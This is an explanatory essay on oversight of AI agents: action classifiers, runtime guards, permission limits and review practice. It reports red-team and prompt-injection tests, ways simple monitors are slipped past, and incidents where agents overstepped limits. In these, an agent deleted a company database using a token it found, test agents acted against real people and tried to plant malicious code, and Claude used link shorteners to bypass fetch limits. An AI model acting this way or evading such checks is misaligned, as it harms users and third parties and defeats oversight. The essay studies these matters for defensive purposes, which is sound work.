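Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions before they run. Reading files and editing them within the project don't need its approval, but most other actions, including shell commands, do. A quick first stage leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

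The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. This avoids the problem of the clerk who worked from the agent's own summaries, but it also leaves the classifier without some facts. If the agent cancels "job 123" and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

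The complete filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6%, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. By using the complete filter, Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

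In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A refund filter could make the same mistake by treating a manager's message, "please sort out this customer's complaint", as permission to refund $400. Anthropic says auto mode is much better than running the agent with no checks, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action.

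The trial with 1,053 testers suggested that few people review that carefully. Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

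These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk in an ordinary session. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. At the reported rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automatic ones would have been seriously harmful, so auto mode would have done slightly worse. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of sessions in either mode or the share that its systems flagged.

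Auto mode was opt-in at the time, so the users who chose it may also have had different habits or less delicate projects than those who didn't. All of them had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the tester trial is stronger evidence because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming work over two weeks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that had succeeded, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the stronger classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The improvement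 therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate in normal use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would attempt unprompted.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in the material an agent reads could make it harm its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. Even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models' own resistance, which presumably comes largely from training, therefore explains nearly all of the auto mode result, and the test provides very little evidence about what the filter adds.

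Willison accepts the result of the tester trial but isn't convinced that auto mode makes agents safe. He wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a harmful program that the agent seems to have a good reason to run. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data and tools that could do harm, which would make a classifier's misses matter much less.

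Independent results partly support his doubt. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing approval systems, including auto mode, on programming tasks that could end in harm, and between 14.8% and 21.2% of them did. In a second set of tasks, an ordinary-looking command started a tool that destroyed files, and harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of cases. Approvers that judged only the text could not distinguish such a command from an identical one that started a harmless tool.

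However, Wu and colleagues used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so they did not test auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. They were also presenting a competing system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and judges its effects. That system reduced harmful outcomes to 6.7% on the first set and 7.8% on the second. A filter evidently does better when it can examine an action's effects, but it can do so in advance only if those effects are reversible, unlike the effects of sending an email to a customer.

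### Whether an instruction counts as a control

Manheim and Homewood count both system prompts and RLHF as controls. In their view, if someone removes the protection by changing the prompt or retraining the model, a control has failed or been circumvented, which is different from never having had one. Jing takes the opposite view, that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism".

Manheim and Homewood make a good point that a control can sometimes fail and still be a control, as car brakes do. In Shang and colleagues' test, putting the rules in the prompt prevented about 85% of the violations, which seems to be at least some control.

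Unlike a car's brakes, an instruction relies on the same model whose behaviour it is supposed to limit, so it is likely to fail in exactly the situations the model misinterprets. If the refund agent wrongly treats two $70 refunds on one coat as separate purchases, it also won't apply the $100 rule. Yue's case is awkward for Manheim and Homewood as well. They could call her lost instruction a control that failed, but if her explanation is right, the agent ran for the rest of the session as if she had never given it.

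Part of this dispute is about the word "control", since both sides accept that an instruction can fail. The word matters in practice when a company tells customers or regulators how it prevents harm. A shop that lists its system prompt as a control on large refunds should also report how often the agent breaks the rule when customers push against it. Jing's view is the better guide for the $100 limit itself, because ordinary software can compare two numbers without interpreting the customer's story. Shang and colleagues likewise note that companies can use such exact checks directly where they exist.

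Many rules are harder to turn into exact checks. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that programmers had written into instruction files for Claude Code. It estimated that the product's built-in controls could enforce only 16.6% of them, and a comparison with human judgements suggested that this was an overestimate. For example, the rule "never commit secrets" forbids saving passwords in a project's shared code, but no permission setting checks what a file contains. The shop has similar rules, such as not promising customers anything it cannot deliver. To enforce them, it may have to rely on instructions, training and filters, and measure how often those fail.

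## Enforced checkpoints and withheld capabilities

Checking a refund against a $100 limit takes no judgement, so ordinary software can enforce the limit if every payment has to pass through it. At an *enforced checkpoint*, software outside the model holds an action until it meets a stated condition. The shop can also withhold a capability, so that the agent has no way to perform the action. Instructions and filters fail some of the time because they depend on a model's judgement, whereas checkpoints and withheld capabilities fail mostly because people wrote flawed rules or left the agent with access it should not have had.

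### A refund cap outside the model

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes one way to limit what an AI agent can do, using an AWS product as his example. The agent runs in an isolated environment that can send messages only to a gateway. The gateway determines which tools the agent has and checks each tool call against fixed rules before passing it on.

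Suppose a customer wants a $140 refund for a coat. The agent proposes "refund $140 on order 123", and the request goes to a small payment program, which refuses it because the amount is over the $100 limit. Only this program holds the credential, the secret key that the payment company requires, so the agent cannot pay the customer some other way.

The comparison gives the same result even if the customer has deceived the agent or the agent's software has dropped the owner's instruction from a summary. Repeated requests might overcome an instruction, but they won't get past a correctly written comparison, which applies the same test each time.

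The customer might persuade the agent to make two refunds of $70 instead. Whether the shop pays both depends on the exact rule.

| Rule in the payment program | First $70 | Second $70 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single refund above $100 | Paid | Paid | The customer gets $140 |
| Only one refund per order | Paid | Refused | An honest customer cannot return two items on different days |
| Refunds on one order may total at most $100 | Paid | Refused | The customer can spread purchases over several orders |

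Brooker's example rule allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price, so a large refund can't be split into smaller ones. The sample code in the same article is looser because its only condition on the refund itself is that the amount be below 500. Two refunds of 450 on one order would each meet that condition.

A limit on the total requires a record of earlier refunds. The payment program must keep this record itself, because the agent might describe two refunds on one coat as refunds for separate purchases. If two $70 requests arrive at the same moment, the program may find a previous total of zero for each and pay both. Processing the refunds on each order one at a time avoids this.

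The $100 cap on each order blocks every larger refund, but it lets through smaller fraudulent ones, such as a dishonest claim for $60. It also limits the shop's losses. Across 1,000 orders, the agent cannot refund more than $100,000, however badly it behaves. A daily limit of $3,000 on all refunds would lower that maximum, but honest customers would have to wait on a busy day.

### Rules that software can enforce exactly

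Some rules suit this kind of enforcement much better than others. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, an IBM Research paper, Baracaldo (2026) rates rules from strict to fuzzy by how precisely they are defined, and enforcement mechanisms from hard to soft by how far they guarantee the result. Database access controls are hard because ordinary code grants or denies each request predictably, whereas a model that judges requests is soft because nobody can guarantee its decision.

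Software can enforce a strict rule, such as a ban on certain words, by matching text. "Prevent hateful speech" is a fuzzy rule and needs a classifier, which will make some mistakes. Baracaldo's main example of a fuzzy rule is "prevent sycophancy", meaning that a model should not flatter users or agree with them too readily. Researchers are still working out what counts as sycophancy, and no existing mechanism can guarantee that a model avoids it.

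Some rules are less precise than they seem. Baracaldo treats "remove SSN and names" as concrete enough for pattern matching, which a developer can combine with softer methods. A US social security number (SSN) has a fixed format, but names such as Grace and Will are also ordinary words, so pattern matching alone would miss some names or delete words that aren't names.

The rule "be fair to customers" is fuzzy too. The owner can turn part of it into a strict rule, such as a thirty-day return period for everyone, and software can enforce that exactly. But the software will then refuse a return from a customer who spent those thirty days in hospital, and the owner may well think that unfair.

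Laws raise a similar problem. Baracaldo notes that machines cannot currently enforce a regulation such as the GDPR directly, and that someone must first break it into smaller requirements. Part of the meaning can be lost in that step. Software can hold a credit refusal until a clerk clicks "confirm", but it cannot establish that the clerk's involvement was meaningful, which the British test requires.

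Baracaldo most strongly criticizes developers who have a strict rule and an exact way to enforce it, but only write the rule into a prompt. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, but does not object to a written rule that guides the agent while something else enforces it. For example, a refund agent whose prompt includes the cap can tell the customer at once that a $140 refund needs a manager's approval, instead of promising the money and then failing to pay it.

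Strict rules can also conflict. In one of Baracaldo's examples, an agent must not send emails but must also alert an emergency contact if a user may be in danger of self-harm. Hospitals handle such conflicts with "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of someone who is not normally their patient, but somebody has to write these exceptions before the emergency happens.

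Some systems use a language model to write the rules and ordinary software to enforce them. An AWS product converts plain-language rules into formal ones, and a research system called Conseca generates a new policy for each context. The software enforces the rule exactly, but the rule may be wrong. If the model turns "no more than $100 back per order" into a $100 limit on each refund, the software will always allow two $70 refunds on the same order.

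### What a runtime guard costs in useful work

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares written rules with enforcement by software. Its guard sits between an agent and its tools and checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorises each action. A web page may give the agent useful information, but it cannot authorise anything. For example, if a customer's uploaded document tells the refund agent to "send a copy of all orders to this address for audit", the document does not authorise the email.

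The guard applies fixed rules and, for sensitive actions, also estimates the risk. That estimate can be wrong, but a low estimate cannot make the guard allow an action that nobody authorised. The estimate can only lead to stricter treatment, such as asking the user, running the action in isolation or blocking it.

The researchers tested three arrangements with one model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 100 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones.

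| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22% | 86% |
| The guard's policy in the prompt only | 17% | 86% |
| Full runtime guard | 4% | 75% |

The instructions stopped only five more attacks than no guard, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The further drop from 17% to 4% is much harder to attribute to chance. But the full guard also tracked where each suggestion came from and looked for risky sequences of actions, so the drop can't be credited to enforcement alone.

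Replacing the instructions with the full guard reduced the share of useful tasks completed by 11 percentage points. Suppose a shop gives its agent 1,000 tasks, ten of which are attacks. At these rates, the full guard would prevent about one more successful attack and leave about 109 more honest tasks unfinished. That may be worthwhile if an attack could empty the shop's bank account, but not if it could only get someone an inexpensive item for free.

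The loss of useful work also depends on the model and the tasks. With three other models, the guard reduced completion of the same harmless tasks by 12 to 18 points. On a second set of tasks, it reduced completion by at most four points, and for one model the share of successful attacks fell from 63.7% to 9.9% with no loss of useful work.

One published case suggests why useful work suffers. An attack relied on untrustworthy documents to produce a ranking of suppliers, and the guard disrupted it by refusing to let an agent open a spreadsheet of those suppliers. The guard would presumably also have refused someone with an honest reason to compare them. Qin and colleagues say that the remaining problem is precision.

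### No tool, no route or no knowledge

An agent may be unable to do something because it lacks the tool or permission, cannot reach what it would act on, or uses a model that never learned how. A developer can also withhold a whole model from release, but these narrower restrictions let people use the model for other work.

Removing a tool works well when the agent's other tools cannot do the same job. The shop's agent has only a few narrow tools, so without the refund tool it cannot pay anyone. A programming agent usually has a much more general tool that lets it run commands on a computer. It can write its own request to a payment company, so removing the refund tool achieves little unless the shop also denies it access to the payment key. A narrower permission is often enough. If the agent's key can look up payments but not make them, it can answer a customer's question without being able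 to send money.

Withholding a route means placing the agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or on a network it cannot leave. The agent may know the payment company's address and hold a valid key, but its messages cannot reach the company. This helps protect against tools and keys the shop has forgotten about. But an agent on a closed network also cannot look up a parcel on a courier's website. The owner will probably open a connection to that site, and then has to consider what else the agent could do through it.

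The third method is used before training. Developers can remove documents about a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data for several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

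The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training. This resistance is especially useful for models that anyone can download, because a user who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the developer's filters and checkpoints.

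Someone can still give a model the information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the text they were given, for instance through a search tool. A developer relying on missing knowledge would therefore also have to restrict how the model could obtain it, which is impossible once other people run the model themselves.

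Filtering is also much too coarse for most business rules. The shop wants its agent to understand refunds and only wants to limit their size.

### Rules that permit too much

How many attacks a checkpoint stops depends on the rule it enforces. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) wrote four monitors of increasing strictness and tested them on 33 variants of attacks on an agent. A monitor that checked only whether the agent was allowed to use a tool would have admitted 27. Adding simple checks on the details of each call reduced this to 18, and more careful versions of those checks reduced it to six. The strictest monitor, which allowed only what the particular task required, would have admitted one.

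The simple checks failed on small differences in how a request was written. An email might have an extra recipient, a web address might resemble a permitted one, or a number might arrive as text. If the shop's program compares only amounts sent as numbers, a request for "140" sent as text could skip the $100 check, and the payment company might still read it as $140. The flaw is easy to fix once someone finds it, but until then the same kind of request will get past the check every time.

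The researchers also ran attacks on agents built on two small language models. With the strictest monitor in place, the models were misled into proposing the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%.

In one of these tests, a softer defence that marked untrusted text and added a detector cut the larger model's rate to 0%, compared with 7.7% behind the monitor. The attacks were fixed in advance, so this doesn't show how well the detector would work against someone who kept trying new wordings. Persistent attackers did defeat such detectors in the researchers' simulations, but the researchers had assumed that detectors weaken under repeated attack, and the larger model's results contradicted that assumption.

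Most of what gets past a strict monitor is harmful use of permitted actions. Aljumaily and colleagues give the examples of an agent filling a report it is allowed to write with false information, and emailing a fraudulent link to a permitted address. Stricter address checks would not stop the email, because the address is correct. Similarly, the shop's agent could stay under the cap and write only to real customers, but still promise each of them a free replacement. A person or a filter would have to read the messages to stop them.

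### A database deleted with a forgotten key

On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a separate test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details, and that it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data.

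The agent found a token, a key that lets software act on someone's account, in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request, and the deletion took nine seconds. Many rental businesses then spent their Saturday serving customers whose bookings they could no longer see.

Written rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, in what Crane calls a confession. Its answer is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion shows that the rules did not stop it.

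Railway did have a checkpoint. It verified the token, found that the token permitted deletion and carried out the request. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The post says every Railway token had this power. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but Railway accepts that its process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious.

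A token restricted to the test environment would probably have prevented the deletion. But most of the limits Railway describes restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted limits on what it could do. A token restricted to the right project but still able to delete its database would have more power than it needs to change a web address.

Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion requests from software took effect immediately. Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and its newer data seemed lost. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that PocketOS got its data back two days after the deletion. Railway says the more recent backups had only looked unavailable.

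Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions requested by software now have the same 48-hour undo period. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a switch rather than a gate, because the deletion goes ahead unless somebody notices and reverses it. PocketOS would have noticed within minutes, but the undo period would be less useful for a database that people consult once a month.

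Railway also offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's conclusion that it is therefore "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. The PocketOS agent did its damage with a key it found on the computer, and a safer connection does not remove old keys from files. The company would have to find and cancel those as well.

### Users who loosen the limits

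People who find a limit inconvenient may remove it. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets it run some shell commands without asking them. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are extremely broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python. The second kind permits almost as much as the first in practice, because a short Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Also, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks altogether.

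These figures show that a permission system can be much stricter in its default settings than in everyday use. They don't measure how much danger the users were in, since some may have run the agent on an isolated computer with nothing valuable on it, where skipping the prompts is reasonable. The figures also come from Anthropic, which published them to argue for its automatic mode.

Approval prompts give users a reason to loosen the rules. Gusto adopted the automatic mode because constant requests for approval were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. The 11-point loss of useful work in Qin and colleagues' test could create the same pressure, because someone will eventually look for the setting that turns off a guard that blocks one legitimate task in ten.

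The strength of a hard limit depends partly on who can change it. In automatic mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let any program run, then restores them when the user leaves that mode. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending private data outside the company, but a user can still take them by switching modes or running the command personally. Companies can set the default mode for everyone and can turn automatic mode off.

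The shop has an easier task, because the person who wants a larger refund is usually the customer, who can't change the settings, though the clerk might be able to. If clerks can raise the $100 cap, they will raise it just when customers are pressuring them. The owner could instead let clerks refer larger refunds to a manager, who can decide each case without changing the cap for the others.

### A test with the internet left open

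In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable, but it misjudged the consequences of giving them internet access.

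In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. One of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, rejected the code. AISI identified 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

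The agents had not escaped from their sandbox, because AISI had chosen to allow internet access from inside it. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. The sandbox also separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but none of them tried to attack those systems, so the incident provides little evidence of how strong that barrier was.

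AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of the unauthorised actions, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Until then, the public was protected mainly by the models' own training and the caution of strangers.

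The maintainer's review was a real control because the malicious code could not enter the project without approval, and the maintainer recognised that something was wrong. The maintainer did much better than most of Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, perhaps because a maintainer knows the project and cares what happens to it. But this was a single success, and AISI did not treat it as reassuring. AISI wrote that in several cases the narrow margin was "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

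AISI is building detailed network controls for its cybersecurity tests, like those it already used in its other evaluations. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in this testing. If agents need internet access only to download tools, AISI could supply the tools in advance or allow connections to a few approved sites.

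Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. The company says the impact was minimal. In one group of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A rule that checks only the address in a request can miss this, because a shortened link hides the destination.

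*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Without a connection, shortened links don't work, and Anthropic does not have to anticipate the next workaround. However, the change makes tests of web browsing less realistic and covers only evaluations. Some of the cases Anthropic described arose while its staff were using Claude for ordinary work, where an agent often needs web access.

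## Reviewing each action or setting limits in advance

When a shop owner caps refunds at $100 in the payment program, that one decision covers every later refund. A clerk who approves refunds has to decide each time, and reviewers miss many errors. People may therefore do better to focus on setting limits and leave routine actions to the AI agent.

### The case for deciding earlier

The argument for setting limits in advance is that an agent acts faster and more often than anyone can review. According to Anthropic, permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In *Running auto mode in production*, another Anthropic article, Vorwerck (2026) says that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once.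 A limit set beforehand applies to every action, whether or not anyone is watching. On this view, people keep more control by deciding in advance what an agent may do than by approving each action.

Hiring more reviewers might solve the problem of volume, but Baum and colleagues describe a problem with reviewing each action that would remain. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. The agent declines meetings on her behalf, each time for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, most of the requests it declines come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. She considers supervising students an important duty and would object to this pattern, but she might have approved each refusal on its own. Approving them one by one would also have used up the time the agent was supposed to save her.

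### Anticipatory oversight

Someone who watches an AI system live, or reads its logs later, reacts to what it has done. In what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight, a person instead sets the boundaries or parameters within which the system will act. In their example, a driver has some control over a car's automatic emergency braking if they can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law.

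Every designer constrains what a product will do, so Baum and Laux need a way to distinguish anticipatory oversight from ordinary design. They require that the person constrain a system already in service, for a particular use, and be able to inspect its behaviour and revise the constraints. Being able to revise them matters most, and Baum and Laux classify a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design. An unchangeable $500 maximum that came with the payment program would be design, while the owner's $100 cap is anticipatory oversight if the owner can compare it with losses and complaints and then change it.

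Baum and colleagues develop the idea into a document they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. The shop's agenda might look like this.

| Content | What the shop might write |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Settle returns quickly and keep regular customers |
| Boundaries | Refund at most $100 per order; email only the customer concerned |
| Considerations | Give long-standing customers the benefit of the doubt |
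| Escalation triggers | Hand over to a person if a customer reports an injury, or if refusals double in a day |

The agent works within the agenda, and the manager later examines what it did. Suppose a month's records show that it refused most claims from customers who wrote in poor English, because it misread their reasons. Although no single refusal broke a rule, the manager can now add a trigger that sends such claims to the clerk. Because triggers bring a person back into the process at moments the shop has chosen, Baum and colleagues see anticipatory oversight as an addition to live review.

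Baum and colleagues also set demanding conditions: the agent has to follow the agenda, people have to be able to compare its records with the agenda, and revisions have to take effect promptly. They think that agents now in use probably don't meet these conditions, and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do. Their argument therefore gives little support to a company that simply wants to drop approvals today.

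### What limits cannot settle

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, because developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. They conclude that people must assess an agent's actions while it runs. Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda will be complete and rely on revision to fill the gaps. But revision protects only later customers, not the first one harmed by a gap.

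An escalation trigger could catch an unforeseen case earlier if something detects that the case is unusual. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems of several agents working together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error. A language model classified the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch their own mistakes. The findings still give the shop a reason to tie its triggers to things that ordinary software can measure, such as a doubling of refusals.

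A $100 cap needs no moment-to-moment attention, but someone has to maintain the limits on an AI system. Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

Inspecting the records is work too, and people may find it discouraging. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. The tutors gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, but they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before using it, and updated the assistant with it only once. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, but the tutors still doubted their impact. A study of eight tutors on one course can't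 show how common the problem is, but it is relevant to Baum and Laux's main condition, because inspection is of little use if its findings rarely change the system.

A person who no longer reviews individual cases may also lose the skill to set good limits. The shop's owner chose the thirty-day rule after years of handling returns, and a successor who has read only the agent's summaries may not know whom the rule treats unfairly. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, most of them highly experienced. One described spending "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size, because an agent had written the code. Mitchell and colleagues cite further evidence of lost skills, but much of it comes from users' own reports or from other activities, such as writing essays with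 a language model. The risk to people who set limits is plausible, but this evidence doesn't measure it.

Finally, people affected by a decision may want someone to answer for it. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for harms their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong, because they could have taken precautions. That person must give reasons, and blame is appropriate only if they can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. A student who lost supervision could demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined a particular request.

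This gives the student someone to complain to, but the explanation may be about the agenda rather than the student. A customer who missed the return deadline while in hospital wants someone to consider their particular case. A shop that stops reviewing refunds individually therefore has more reason to let customers appeal to a person.

### Redesigning agents around their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that using agents wears down the abilities people need to review them, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They want developers to take the needs of an agent's overseers as seriously as the agent's capabilities.

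Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make agents harder to review. Developers often use people's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired reviewers quickly approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training may produce more plans like that. They present this as a possible effect and have not measured it.

Some of their proposals change what the reviewer sees and does. One, which Sterz and colleagues also suggest, is to have the clerk decide before seeing the agent's recommendation. Before a large refund, the shop's software could display the question "What evidence would change your mind?" and require explicit verification. It could also group related actions so that the clerk judges a whole complaint instead of five separate steps.

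Other proposals are for the employer. The shop would have the clerk regularly handle refunds without the agent, take required breaks and rotate between tasks. It would not let anyone review work whose approval benefits them, and it would drop targets that reward speed. It could also watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, which may mean the clerk's attention is slipping. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data.

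Like advocates of advance limits, Mitchell and colleagues would specify what an agent may do without approval, to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. The two sides disagree about what happens between those decisions. Mitchell and colleagues worry that a person who has left an agent to work alone for hours won't understand the situation when it asks for a decision. But their remedies add effort, and they note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

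Keeping routine approvals would do little to resolve this. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and approving harmless commands probably doesn't teach anyone to recognise a harmful one. The shop could remove most approvals and still follow much of Mitchell and colleagues' advice, as long as the clerk spends some of the saved time handling real cases. If it only removes the approvals, their objection still applies. They list their proposals and call for others to evaluate them, so nobody yet knows how well the whole set would work.

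### Rejected plans and rejected commands

Developers can also review an agent's plan before it starts work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. If that is right, reviewing plans would be a good use of limited attention, since one plan may cover hundreds of commands.

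However, reviewers who were equally careful with plans and commands could produce the same figures. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands deserved rejection, someone who judged every one correctly would reject those shares. Plans probably do deserve rejection more often, because the agent can misunderstand the request, propose too much work or choose an approach the user dislikes, whereas most commands are routine. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet, and it may be how a user asks for changes. To find out whether users review plans more attentively or just dislike more of them, researchers would have to plant a known danger in some plans and count how many people noticed, as in Anthropic's trial with commands.

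Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues provide some independent evidence that developers pay attention to plans. Developers questioned agents about their plans, split the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves, partly to reduce the effort of reviewing later. But several then treated the agreed plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, with one saying, "I don't care what it does in between."

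That trust may be misplaced. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 34 of the 95 failures began while an agent was carrying out an action, compared with 24 while it was choosing a plan or its next step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) also cites research by He and colleagues, which found that involving users in planning does not help them trust agents appropriately. The 39% figure shows that users often want something different from what the agent proposes. Planning is therefore a good time to ask them what they want, even if they would miss a dangerous step.

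### What review costs in practice

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched their agents work and mostly reviewed the code afterwards. The agents produced a lot of unfamiliar code. When a developer asked for a correction, the agent might also change something else, so the developer had to review the code again. Some read every line of code meant for a larger system, but others let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in mid-2025. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring easier to skip.

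Experienced users of Claude Code seem to be moving in a similar direction. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which these users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, use of automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have replaced a gate with a switch. They may interrupt more because their judgement is better, or because they no longer approve each step and so have to interrupt the agent to stop it.

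Better displays can make review faster without making it more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 people used it for tasks such as comparing aquarium ticket prices, and 16 of 31 attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers later built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

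Careful review takes time, so the shop has to decide which refunds get it. Suppose a clerk has eight hours for 1,000 refunds, 50 of them fraudulent. Assume a hurried review catches 20% of the frauds it covers and a careful one catches 90%.

| What the clerk reviews | Time per refund | Frauds among them | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 refunds | 29 seconds | 50 | 10 |
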